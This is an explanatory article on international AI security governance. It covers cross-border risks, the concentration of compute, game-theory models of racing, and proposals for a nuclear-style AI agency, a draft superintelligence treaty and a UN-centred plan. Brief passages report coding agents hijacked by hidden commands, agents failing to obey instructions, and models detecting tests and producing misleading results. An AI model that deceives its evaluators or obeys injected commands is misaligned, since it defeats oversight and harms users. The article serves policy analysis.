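# Global AI security governance: how countries share the risks and benefits of AI

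## Why AI risks cross borders and what countries can share

Global AI security governance is the set of agreements, institutions and proposals through which countries try to manage the dangers of AI together. Security risk here means the chance of serious harm from AI through misuse, accident, loss of human control or military use, so it includes what English usually splits into "safety" and "security".

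Most of the worry is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer trains such a model by running huge amounts of text, code and images through specialized chips, and needs more chips to run the finished model. The industry calls these chips and the data centres that house them compute. Training produces a large file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Developers also use models to build AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, for example on the web or in software.

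No single body governs AI security worldwide. Existing arrangements and proposals include a UN scientific panel, joint testing by national institutes, a new organization in Shanghai, and plans for an agency modelled on nuclear control. Political scientists call this a regime complex, meaning several partly overlapping institutions that deal with one subject and have no higher authority over them. The case for such institutions starts from the facts that harm from AI can begin in one country and reach another, and that very few countries build the systems that could cause it.

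### Four routes across a border

AI agents can act wherever the internet reaches. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts under a UN mandate, describes agents that browse the web, run code and operate entire computers with decreasing human oversight. According to the panel, there is no scientific guarantee that agents will obey their instructions, and there is growing evidence that they sometimes do not. Attackers have also hijacked widely used coding agents by hiding commands in documentation and code that the agents read, succeeding in up to 84% of attempts. The hidden commands may be on a server in one country, the agent may run in a second, and the damage may occur in a third. A government may find no identifiable person to hold responsible.

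AI risks can also cross borders through the model itself. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download ("open-weight" models), and nobody can recall the copies afterward. Users abroad can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards, and the developer can neither see this nor stop it. A thief who copies the weights of a closed model can do the same. The UN panel rates a developer's ability to prevent misuse of a model with published weights as almost nil, but says the safeguards on closed models are currently insufficient too. The developer's lack of control creates this risk, but it also makes open models attractive to poorer countries, which can keep sensitive data at home and use the models without a foreign supplier being able to cut off access.

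Shared software also spreads harm across borders, though less visibly. Banks, hospitals and ministries all over the world run the same operating systems and browsers, so a flaw found in one place can be used to attack machines everywhere. In the spring of 2026, according to the UN panel, new frontier models found many such flaws within a few weeks of testing. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for exceptional security, for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tools had run the code containing it five million times without detecting it. Defenders found these flaws before attackers did, and the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. But one model also turned publicly known flaws in Linux, the software at the core of most of the world's servers, into working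 attacks. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw it repairs, so countries that update their machines slowly are exposed until they install it.

The last route is military. Qi Haotian, who teaches international relations at Peking University, wrote in China-US Focus that the United States and China have already built AI widely into their weapons and support systems, and that it shortens the time between detecting a target and firing. With less time to check, either side is more likely to misread a situation, and a clash between two large powers would affect other countries too. The UN panel does not cover this risk because its mandate excludes military AI.

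### Where the systems come from

By the usual estimate, the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China has 15% and everyone else has 10%. The UN panel took these figures from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which estimated them in March 2025 from incomplete data. The same study put China's share at about 40% at the start of 2022, but the researchers could not tell whether that peak was real or an effect of thin coverage. They also note that a machine's location does not show who owns it or who can use it, because owners may have their headquarters elsewhere and capacity on many of the machines can be rented over the cloud.

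A newer estimate, made with a different method, is similar. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, traces chips through customs records and domestic production in its data collection *Geopolitics of AI*. It finds that since 2022 some 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Ownership is even more concentrated, with five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) holding an estimated 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. Germany, Japan and France have long been strong in traditional supercomputing but play only marginal roles in AI supercomputing, according to Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*.

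The number of models produced is a little less lopsided. According to figures cited by the UN panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. Private firms made 91% of these models, so companies make many decisions about safeguards and release without any government involvement. Neither leading country could build its systems entirely alone. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes, and it depends on Dutch machines to do so.

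Most governments are exposed to the risks of AI but have little influence over them. The UN panel judges that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise even to assess a frontier model. Safeguards also tend to work less well for their citizens, because models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. One advantage of concentrated AI development is that few parties would have to sign an agreement. Open-weight releases gradually reduce that advantage, because each one gives a capable model to people whom no signatory controls.

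### Why one country cannot protect itself

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much national rules can achieve. Suppose twenty developers around the world work independently, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster that hits every country. The chance that all twenty get through the year safely is 0.99^20, or about 81.8%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 18.2%.

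If one country hosts five of the twenty developers and makes each halve its risk to 0.5%, the overall chance falls by about two percentage points, to 16.1%. That country alone bears the burden of its rules. Even if it closed all five developers, the chance would still be 14.0%. If all twenty halve their risk, the chance drops to 9.5%, a reduction no country can achieve by itself. A single developer can also cancel out the others' reductions. If nineteen halve their risk and the twentieth lets its own rise to 10%, the overall chance returns to 18.2%.

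Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the assumption of independence is certainly wrong. Developers copy one another's methods, so one hidden mistake could affect several of them at the same time, and an accident at one firm might make the others more careful. The risk is also unlikely to be spread evenly across twenty developers. If most of it lies with a handful of companies in the United States and China, those two governments could remove most of it, though neither could do so alone. A country without AI developers can limit the damage at home, for instance by patching its software quickly, but passing stricter laws for developers would not help it.

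### Two games

Whether governments will ask their developers for caution depends partly on what they expect their rivals to do. Two simple models from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on the choices of others, illustrate this. In each, two states choose at the same time between racing and caution, which means slower development and more testing. The points, which are again invented, show how good each outcome is for state A and for state B.

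| A's choice | B's choice | Prisoner's dilemma (A, B) | Assurance game (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | Caution | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Caution | Racing | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Racing | Caution | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Racing | Racing | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state always gets one point more by racing than by being cautious: 4 instead of 3 if its rival is cautious, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been cautious. Better information does not help, because a state gains by racing even when it is certain that its rival will be cautious. Changing the rewards does help. If a state receives a benefit worth 1 point only if it chooses caution, racing no longer has an advantage, and a larger benefit makes caution the better choice whatever the rival does. A benefit that the state receives either way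 would leave the advantage of racing unchanged, so somebody must be able to check what the state did.

The assurance game differs only in that a state facing a cautious rival does best by being cautious too, earning 4 points instead of 3. But each state may fear being the only cautious one. Let *p* be a state's estimate of the probability that its rival will be cautious. Caution then earns 4*p* on average, while racing earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so caution is at least as good when *p* is 2/3 or more. A state that is 60% sure its rival will be cautious will still race, because it expects 2.6 points from racing and 2.4 from caution. Two states that both want the cautious outcome can therefore fail to reach it just because they doubt each other. The outcome depends on information and trust, but rewards can still help, because a benefit of 1 point for caution lowers the required confidence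 from 2/3 to 1/3.

People disagree about whether the AI race is closer to a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Qi reports a view current in the United States that the winner of the race will dominate the world's future development, and anyone who believes that faces something like a prisoner's dilemma. Fudan University in Shanghai has published the opposite case, that the race framing is strategically counterproductive because no country controls the supply chains and talent by itself, and because talk of a race encourages states to put speed before safety and discourages them from sharing what they know about risks. On this view, the payoffs are closer to those of an assurance game. The disagreement depends on how much a lead is worth compared with avoiding a disaster that would harm everyone, and no one has measured either. States also deal with each other repeatedly, so each can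 respond to racing by racing later. That threat can keep both sides cautious even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that each can see what the other has done.

### What there is to share

Countries can share warnings, the work of prevention, losses, and benefits. The first three are forms of risk sharing, and they serve different purposes.

Governments can warn each other about accidents, attacks and newly found flaws. A warning is easy to send, although it may expose a weakness of the sender, and it gives others time to disconnect a system or install a fix. Regular warnings also give rivals some evidence of each other's conduct, which they need in an assurance game. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, proposes that the United States and China explore ways to communicate about AI incidents, especially when nobody is sure who caused them, along with technical exchanges on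 testing and exercises for system failures. It hopes only to build enough trust to manage risks while the political differences remain.

Prevention includes testing models, writing standards and repairing common software. Dividing this work saves each country from repeating it, and small countries can help by finding problems that testers in California or Beijing are poorly placed to catch. The UN panel gives the example of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". It also gives a hypothetical example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that runs through mobile money in local languages.

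When prevention fails, states can pool the losses, much as insurers do. Pooling helps the victims but does not by itself make a disaster less likely.

Benefit sharing means giving countries that do not build leading AI access to models, compute, money, skills or revenue. Many supporters justify it on grounds of fairness or development. The prisoner's dilemma suggests that it could also reward countries for caution. These purposes conflict, because a benefit that rewards caution must be one the giver can withhold. A supplier can cut off access to a model on its own servers, but it cannot take back published weights. Recipients fear this power to withhold. The UN panel warns that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration but UN's Vision Entrenches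 It* (McNeil, 2026) raises the same concern about the UN's own plans.

### Which risks invite cooperation

In practice, the same two governments cooperate and compete on AI at the same time, whereas the two games treat AI as one subject on which states do one or the other. In *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), Qi (2025) tries to explain when they do which, using two properties of a risk. Its level is how severe the consequences would be, and its recognizability is how likely people are to identify it. Tests and audits can find a coding error or a data leak early, but effects that build up over years or arise when complex systems interact tend to become apparent late. Qi argues that a risk both sides can recognize gives them a common expectation of the threat, while one they cannot recognize creates suspicion. Combining the two properties gives four types of relation.

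| | High level of risk | Low level of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to recognize | Regulatory control: defensive cooperation | Joint development: active cooperation |
| Hard to recognize | Racing and confrontation: a tendency to conflict | Cautious separation: a tendency to decouple |

AI in nuclear command is the main example of regulatory control. Although their governments were competing hard in military AI, Presidents Xi and Biden stressed in Lima in November 2024 that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. They wanted to avoid a catastrophe rather than make joint progress. Qi's examples of joint development are Chinese–German work on digital factories and AI for farming in poorer countries. Racing and confrontation covers autonomous weapons, AI in cyberattacks and the American restrictions on chips for China. AI's demand for electricity illustrates cautious separation, the least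 familiar type. No state sees an urgent threat to its security, the long-run effects are hard to foresee, and each state makes its own arrangements.

States may also disagree about how high a risk is. When they can all recognize the risk, the side that sees little danger asks for cooperation while the other adds safeguards. For example, the European Union and China rate the dangers of data misuse higher than the United States does. In 2020 the EU's top court struck down the arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, and a new one followed only after the United States had strengthened its protections. When the risk is also hard to recognize, Qi expects friction, as between the United States and Russia over autonomous weapons.

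These positions can change. Better testing can make a dangerous capability easier to recognize and so move a relation from confrontation towards control, which is a strong argument for testing jointly. A relation can also move the other way. The UN panel reports that leading models increasingly detect when someone is testing them and can produce misleading results. If that continues, some risks that evaluators can now find will become harder to recognize, and Qi's reasoning implies that rivals will trust each other less as a result.

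The scheme is better at sorting cases than at predicting them. Qi chose the examples because they were typical of each type, so they illustrate the theory more than they test it, and Qi grants that risk alone cannot fully explain relations between states. In the military cases, for example, the dangers of AI in nuclear command are not obviously easier to recognize than those of an autonomous weapon. A simpler explanation may be that a nuclear accident would ruin both sides, which resembles the assurance game, while a better autonomous weapon promises one side an advantage, which resembles the prisoner's dilemma.

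## Proposals for an international AI agency modelled on nuclear control

On 22 May 2023, OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an international authority over the most powerful AI projects. In *Governance of superintelligence*, they wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear programmes into weapons programmes.

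The proposed authority would oversee any project above a set level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether models meet safety standards and restrict their release. The founders hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make this feasible. They wanted to leave smaller projects alone and let each country decide matters such as what an AI may say.

At the Security Council's first high-level meeting on AI, in July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres also called for an international regulator similar to the IAEA. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University recount this in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Crossing the Nuclear Analogy Trap"), an article that criticizes the comparison with nuclear technology.

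Under nuclear control, countries accept inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. OpenAI's founders proposed similar inspections for AI, but offered nothing to countries that have no leading AI developers.

### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any. In return, the five countries that the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and to share civilian nuclear technology. Recipients must accept safeguards, the IAEA's term for its system of records and inspections. The agency also keeps a bank of low-enriched uranium for members that cannot obtain reactor fuel elsewhere. Klein and Patrick's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) points out that countries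 accepted these strict conditions because nobody else would supply the technology.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly count nuclear material. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, both of which are hard to make. Operators of civilian plants record what they hold, and inspectors compare those records with what they find to check whether anything is missing. The agency monitors over 700 declared facilities. Between visits, it relies on more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals, according to IAEA figures that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) quote in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

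*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the IAEA handles a breach. Inspectors report to a Board of Governors with 35 member countries. Thirteen hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22. The IAEA cannot punish violators itself, but the Board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorize military action.

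An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed that the country had broken its obligations. Security Council sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran agreed to limits and closer inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018. IAEA reports confirmed that Iran kept to it at first, but Iran complied less and less as American sanctions grew. The inspectors did their job, but they depended on outsiders for the first tip and on the great powers to act on their findings.

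### Four bodies instead of one

In July 2023, two months after the OpenAI post, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) listed the tasks that might need an international body and grouped them into four institutions. The researchers, who worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and universities, did not claim that their grouping was the best one.

| Proposed body | What it would do | Existing models |
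|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess the opportunities and dangers of advanced AI and build agreement among experts | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | The International Civil Aviation Organization; the IAEA |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or develop leading AI systems and distribute access to them | The vaccine alliance Gavi; the IAEA's fuel bank |
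| AI Safety Project | Bring together researchers, compute and models to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse | The particle physics laboratory CERN |

The Commission would have had little research to assess. The climate panel's latest report drew on 14,000 scientific papers, and no comparable body of research existed on the risks of advanced AI. Governments might also push the Commission's findings towards their own interests, and a membership that represents every region could include fewer people who work on frontier AI. The UN scientific panel is now a working body of this kind.

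The Governance Organization would struggle to keep up, because international standards take years to negotiate and AI changes within months. It would also have trouble deciding which systems to cover, since billions of people already use AI in some form. States would need a reason to join, and civil aviation offers a precedent. Countries close their airspace to flights from places without international certification, and they could similarly refuse AI products from countries that fail an international check. Ho and colleagues leave open how closely the organization would monitor its members. The options range from self-reporting by states, as under the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of large data centres.

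The Collaborative corresponds to the civilian half of the nuclear bargain, because it could reward countries that accept safety rules with access to its models. Ho and colleagues doubt that it would be an especially good form of development aid, since poor countries also lack the infrastructure and training to use AI. They also note that a model powerful enough to attract members may be dangerous if misused. The nuclear fuel bank largely avoids this problem because low-enriched uranium can fuel a reactor but needs further enrichment to make a bomb, while general-purpose AI has no obvious equivalent.

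Companies might refuse to give the Safety Project their models for fear that someone would copy them. Some of the work, such as designing tests, requires only sending questions to a model, but studying its inner workings requires the weights. The project could also draw safety researchers away from the firms where they are most needed, although people could hold posts in both places.

### Lessons from weapons agreements

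Wasil and colleagues compared the IAEA with four other arrangements: the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate export controls on arms and related technology.

They conclude above all that an agreement needs verification, meaning that other parties check whether a country or company keeps its promises. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was a member and still ran a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, that employed more than 50,000 people. Western governments learned how large it was only after two of its scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a member can demand an inspection of another at 12 hours' notice, and the accused country has no right to refuse.

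Detecting a violation does not guarantee a response, however. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. The other members suspended its rights in 2021, but Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria from harsher measures.

Voting rules matter too. The Wassenaar Arrangement makes all decisions by consensus, which has let Russia delay changes to the lists of controlled goods, and the other members have no procedure for expelling it. A treaty between two countries avoids such deadlock but depends on relations between them. Russia halted inspections under New START, the latest of the START treaties, in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. For AI, Wasil and colleagues suggest either a treaty between the United States and China or a broader body in which all regions have seats and the leading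 AI countries have permanent seats or extra votes.

They also warn that inspections could expose confidential information. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect companies' confidential information and partly because it expected violators to escape detection. Someone inspecting an AI company might see its model weights or training methods, which a rival could use directly.

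Five cases cannot show that inspections make agreements work. Governments may accept inspectors more readily where cheating is already hard, as with missile silos, than where a small laboratory can conceal it. The prospects for a similar agreement on AI therefore depend heavily on how easily dangerous AI development can be hidden.

### A treaty draft for AI

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft treaty with a commentary. The institute is an American non-profit that considers superintelligence a likely cause of human extinction. The draft would forbid the development of superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades, whereas OpenAI's founders wanted to supervise its development. The founders thought in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would require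 something like a global surveillance regime, and the draft gives an idea of what that would involve.

**Limits on training.** The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. It bans any training run of more than 10^24 operations. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must submit its code and data for review, use only methods from an approved list, and wait for written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs need no permission. Developers may keep running older models, but may not use more than 10^23 operations to retrain one.

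These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computation instead. They set the ceiling below the level they considered dangerous to leave room for error. An international body could exempt uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

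Under the draft, governments would track AI chips to enforce the limits. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that the government has declared. Governments would have 120 days to find and register such groups, and would have to announce any transfer two weeks ahead. Monitors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is practical because so few companies make them.

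The figure of 16 H100s fits the limits on training. Under good conditions, 16 of these chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24. A hobbyist could therefore cross the lower threshold unobserved, but reaching the upper one would be impractical.

**Checks on use.** Inside a declared data centre, inspectors would have to tell whether chips are running an existing model or training a new one. One method is to restrict the cables between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a model does. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power consumption, or rerun some declared jobs to check whether the operator described them truthfully. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Chips that securely report their own use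 would make inspections less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expect them to take two to five years to develop.

**Limits on research.** The draft also prohibits research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on more efficient AI chips. Officials could check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organizations. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum. Scher and colleagues count roughly 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies, which they consider few enough to monitor. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

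**Decisions and enforcement.** An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty. Other countries could join the treaty but would have to negotiate a seat on the council. They would have a strong incentive to join, since members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. Members would respond to violations first with diplomacy, sanctions and export controls, and could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Chips would be easier to disable because they would be kept in known places.

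The council could order a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours, but only by consensus. As written, this would let China and the United States each block inspections on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. The draft relies instead on each power's own intelligence services, and forbids members to interfere with satellites and similar means of observation. That may be realistic, but it gives smaller countries little protection if the two powers agree to overlook each other's violations.

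Scher and colleagues do not think governments would sign this now. They list its drawbacks, which include the loss of useful AI, the end of the American lead and possible leaks of secrets through inspections. They also think half-measures would achieve little. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that if both countries paused without worldwide enforcement, the next competitor would catch up within a couple of years.

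Scher and colleagues accept that a state which monitors chips and researchers could use those powers against its citizens, but they argue that the present course is worse because it could leave control of superintelligence to between one and ten people. This argument persuades only those who think superintelligence is possible fairly soon, because anyone who doubts that sees no comparable danger to weigh against the new surveillance powers.

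### What inspectors can and cannot count

Chips are the best counterpart to uranium. They are physical objects that few companies can make, and large numbers of them need a building and a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find.

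If 16 H100s need two years to perform 10^24 operations, 1,000 of them need roughly 12 days. A hidden site of that size, which inspectors might miss, could therefore break the treaty's main limit in less than two weeks. A run a hundred times larger, at 10^26 operations, would take the same site more than three years, which would give intelligence services and whistleblowers more time to expose it. The low limit provides a margin of safety, but inspectors could not be confident that everyone respects it.

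Models themselves cannot be counted this way, because copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, whereas removing plutonium from a store leaves less than the accounts record. The draft limits how far people may retrain models whose weights are already public, but does not try to recall them.

The amount of computing needed to train a dangerous model also falls over time, whereas physics sets how much uranium a bomb needs. On past trends, developers need about a third as many operations each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and 16 chips could then train it in a week. A single invention can speed this up. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required operations by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. The draft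 bans research because a fixed limit on chips would otherwise soon lose its effect. But enforcing the ban means monitoring what people think about and write down rather than counting objects, and nuclear inspections offer much less guidance for that.

In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that running the models that existed then would probably not advance AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. By late 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading developers and does a growing share of their research. Inspectors would now need to know what developers use models for as well as what they train, which Scher and colleagues had warned would require more invasive controls.

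### The case against the comparison

Su and Jia think the nuclear comparison misleads governments in two ways. One mistake is to infer that nuclear weapons and AI are alike because both stand out from the other technologies of their time. In Su and Jia's view, the two differ in the ways that matter for regulation. Nuclear technology came out of secret laboratories and has a limited set of uses, while AI depends heavily on open-source work and gets its value from spreading into many fields. Su and Jia find solar power a closer match to AI because it also spreads widely without central control.

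The risks also differ. A nuclear regulator knows what the danger is but may not know where it is, which Su and Jia call information asymmetry. AI involves what they call shared ignorance, because neither regulators nor developers can predict what will go wrong or where. Inspections can reduce information asymmetry but can do less about shared ignorance, so Su and Jia prefer rules that governments adjust as they learn. They fear that nuclear-style control would make AI a matter of national security and secrecy, which would slow innovation and widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

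The other mistake is to treat AI as a contest between two powers. The Cold War had two blocs with almost no economic ties, while China and the United States trade heavily and many other countries and companies matter. Su and Jia argue that treating the two countries as a new pair of nuclear rivals encourages the arms race that the comparison is meant to prevent. They add that developing countries remember how the non-proliferation treaty restricted latecomers, and may hurry to build AI before similar restrictions are imposed.

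Scher and colleagues' draft answers some of Su and Jia's points, though it was not written as a reply. On the technology, they say that training a frontier model still takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, so the most dangerous stage remains concentrated even if its products spread. Su and Jia partly agree, since they write that regulators should control the components through which the technology spreads rather than its final uses. On the number of powers, Scher and colleagues say that the United States and China lead in AI and together have enough influence to bring in nearly everyone else. They cite earlier treaties only as evidence that governments can agree to such measures, not as proof that the measures would work for AI.

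Both sides accept that nobody can predict what advanced AI will do. Su and Jia want to learn by regulating and correcting, while Scher and colleagues want to stop early because they think the world might not recover from the first serious mistake. If mistakes with AI are usually recoverable, Su and Jia have the better case, and a near-total halt would sacrifice a great deal for little. But if even one kind of mistake is unrecoverable, flexible rules might adapt too late. The history of nuclear control cannot show which is true. Su and Jia seem to be right about the politics of this particular draft, because a two-member council reproduces the arrangement they expect latecomers to resent.

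### One agency or a regime complex

In a March 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Klein and Patrick thought that the search for a single institution had already faded. They expected a regime complex, in which separate bodies handle science, standards, benefit sharing and security. This arrangement lets governments choose the members to suit each task. A UN body can include every country, while a few countries with the relevant technology can deal with an urgent matter faster. Governments can also start with voluntary codes instead of waiting years for a treaty that many would refuse to sign.

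Klein and Patrick see two main drawbacks. With nobody in charge, some problems may be neglected while several institutions work on others. Governments can also choose whichever body suits them or found a rival one. Competition between suppliers particularly weakens the nuclear-style bargain. If the United States and its allies attach strict conditions to their AI, a country that dislikes them may turn to China.

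As of December 2026, the world's arrangements are closer to their forecast than to Guterres's proposal. But the choice between one agency and many is less stark than it sounds, because nuclear control itself involves several institutions. The IAEA dates from 1957, thirteen years before the non-proliferation treaty took effect. Washington and Moscow negotiated over their arsenals in separate talks, and a group of 48 supplier countries coordinates export controls. Unlike AI, though, the nuclear field has one inspectorate that works almost everywhere.

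The case for a central body is strongest for inspections. If two inspectorates applied different limits, developers would have a reason to move to where the limits were looser, and each bloc would have grounds to distrust the other's findings. Scientific panels, by contrast, can disagree without much harm and may catch each other's errors. A central inspectorate would not have to set every country's rules or distribute aid, so governments could create one alongside other institutions in a regime complex.

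Supporters of either approach could begin with similar steps. Klein and Patrick suggest codes of conduct and confidence-building measures, such as shared testing standards and exchanges of information about military AI. Scher and colleagues offer a staged version of their plan, which starts with confidence-building and transparency long before any ban. The two groups disagree about how long those early stages can safely last. In 2024, Klein and Patrick considered the danger of extinction theoretical and saw little prospect of a treaty soon. Scher and colleagues expect each year of delay to put more chips in more places and make small clusters more powerful, until inspectors can no longer keep track of them.

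## The World Internet Conference plan for a UN-centred system

A Chinese-led plan would keep many separate institutions but have the United Nations coordinate them. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) sets out the plan. Zeng Yi, head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the University of Cambridge, led the report. The conference released it in Wuzhen, China, on 8 November 2025, according to China Daily (2025), and it appeared on the preprint server arXiv a year later.

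### Who is behind it

Everyone in the writing group worked for a Chinese institution or for the conference. The wider list of contributors includes the British computer scientist Wendy Hall, scholars from Germany, Brazil and Russia, and experts from Sri Lanka and an Arab technology organization. Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and other Chinese companies took part, but no American AI developer did.

The World Internet Conference began in 2014 as an annual event in Wuzhen that promoted China's model of internet governance. In 2022 it declared itself an international organization, which Jiaxing Li of the South China Morning Post described as part of Beijing's efforts to spread its vision of cyberspace. The World Internet Conference (2026) lists six founders: the mobile industry association GSMA, Alibaba, Tencent, a Chinese research laboratory, and two Chinese bodies, one for internet emergencies and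 one for domain names. The head of the Communist Party's Publicity Department spoke at the inauguration, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Inaugural Ceremony Held in Beijing* (2022). The chairman, Zhuang Rongwen, also directs the Cyberspace Administration of China, the state internet regulator, according to Zawya's *The 2026 World Internet Conference Asia-Pacific Summit Concludes Successfully* (2026).

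The World Internet Conference (2024) counted 190 members from around 40 countries, all of them organizations, companies or individuals. The conference cannot commit any government to the plan, but its chair is the director of the state regulator, so the plan is probably a fair guide to what Beijing would welcome.

### Four aims and 25 mechanisms

The plan has four aims. The first is safety, which means keeping up with fast-moving technology and preventing misuse and catastrophe. The second is inclusiveness, so that poorer countries can use AI and help write the rules. The plan cites a UN finding that only 7 of the 193 member states took part in all seven major AI governance initiatives of recent years, while 118 took part in none. The third is clear responsibilities, so that governments, companies, researchers and the public each know their tasks. The fourth is multilateralism, which means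 doing all this through the UN.

An appendix turns the aims into 25 mechanisms: ten for safety, nine for inclusiveness, four for responsibilities and two for multilateralism. Each entry lists a problem, a remedy, the expected result and an existing institution to learn from. The table has no column for costs, deadlines or the body in charge, and only a few entries mention who would do the work.

### Warnings, tests and a common scale

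Countries would form an early-warning network to track new AI capabilities, share news of safety incidents and publish regular joint assessments. The plan draws on the UN climate panel's data sharing and the IAEA's reporting system. Its model for urgent alerts is a convention that requires states to notify others immediately of a nuclear accident that could affect them.

An urgent warning needs a rule about what to report and when, and the plan has none. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) explains that American nuclear rules require reports of failures that could have led to harm, even if none was near. In 2024, for example, one operator reported that a plant's secondary containment had been out of action for eight hours. By contrast, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that the EU's AI Act and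 California's law on frontier models, SB 53, mostly require reports only after actual harm. A developer whose model weights were stolen might therefore have no duty to report the theft until somebody had been hurt.

Few countries could contribute to such a network today. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also led for the World Internet Conference, examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

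The shared evaluation tools would include testing platforms, standard sets of test questions and a library of methods for assessing risk. They would help the many governments that cannot examine a frontier model themselves. The drafters based them on the World Health Organization's system for reporting epidemics, an odd choice because that system gathers news of outbreaks and does not build tests. Sharing the tools also carries risks, because developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen, and questions about biological weapons may be dangerous in themselves. Some tools would therefore have to stay secret, and the drafters do not say which countries could use those.

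The common severity scale has a better precedent. The IAEA's International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated 7. Foreign governments and the public can judge from a single number roughly how worried to be. But the country where the accident happens sets the rating, and Japan first rated Fukushima 4, then 5, and raised it to 7 only a month after the accident began.

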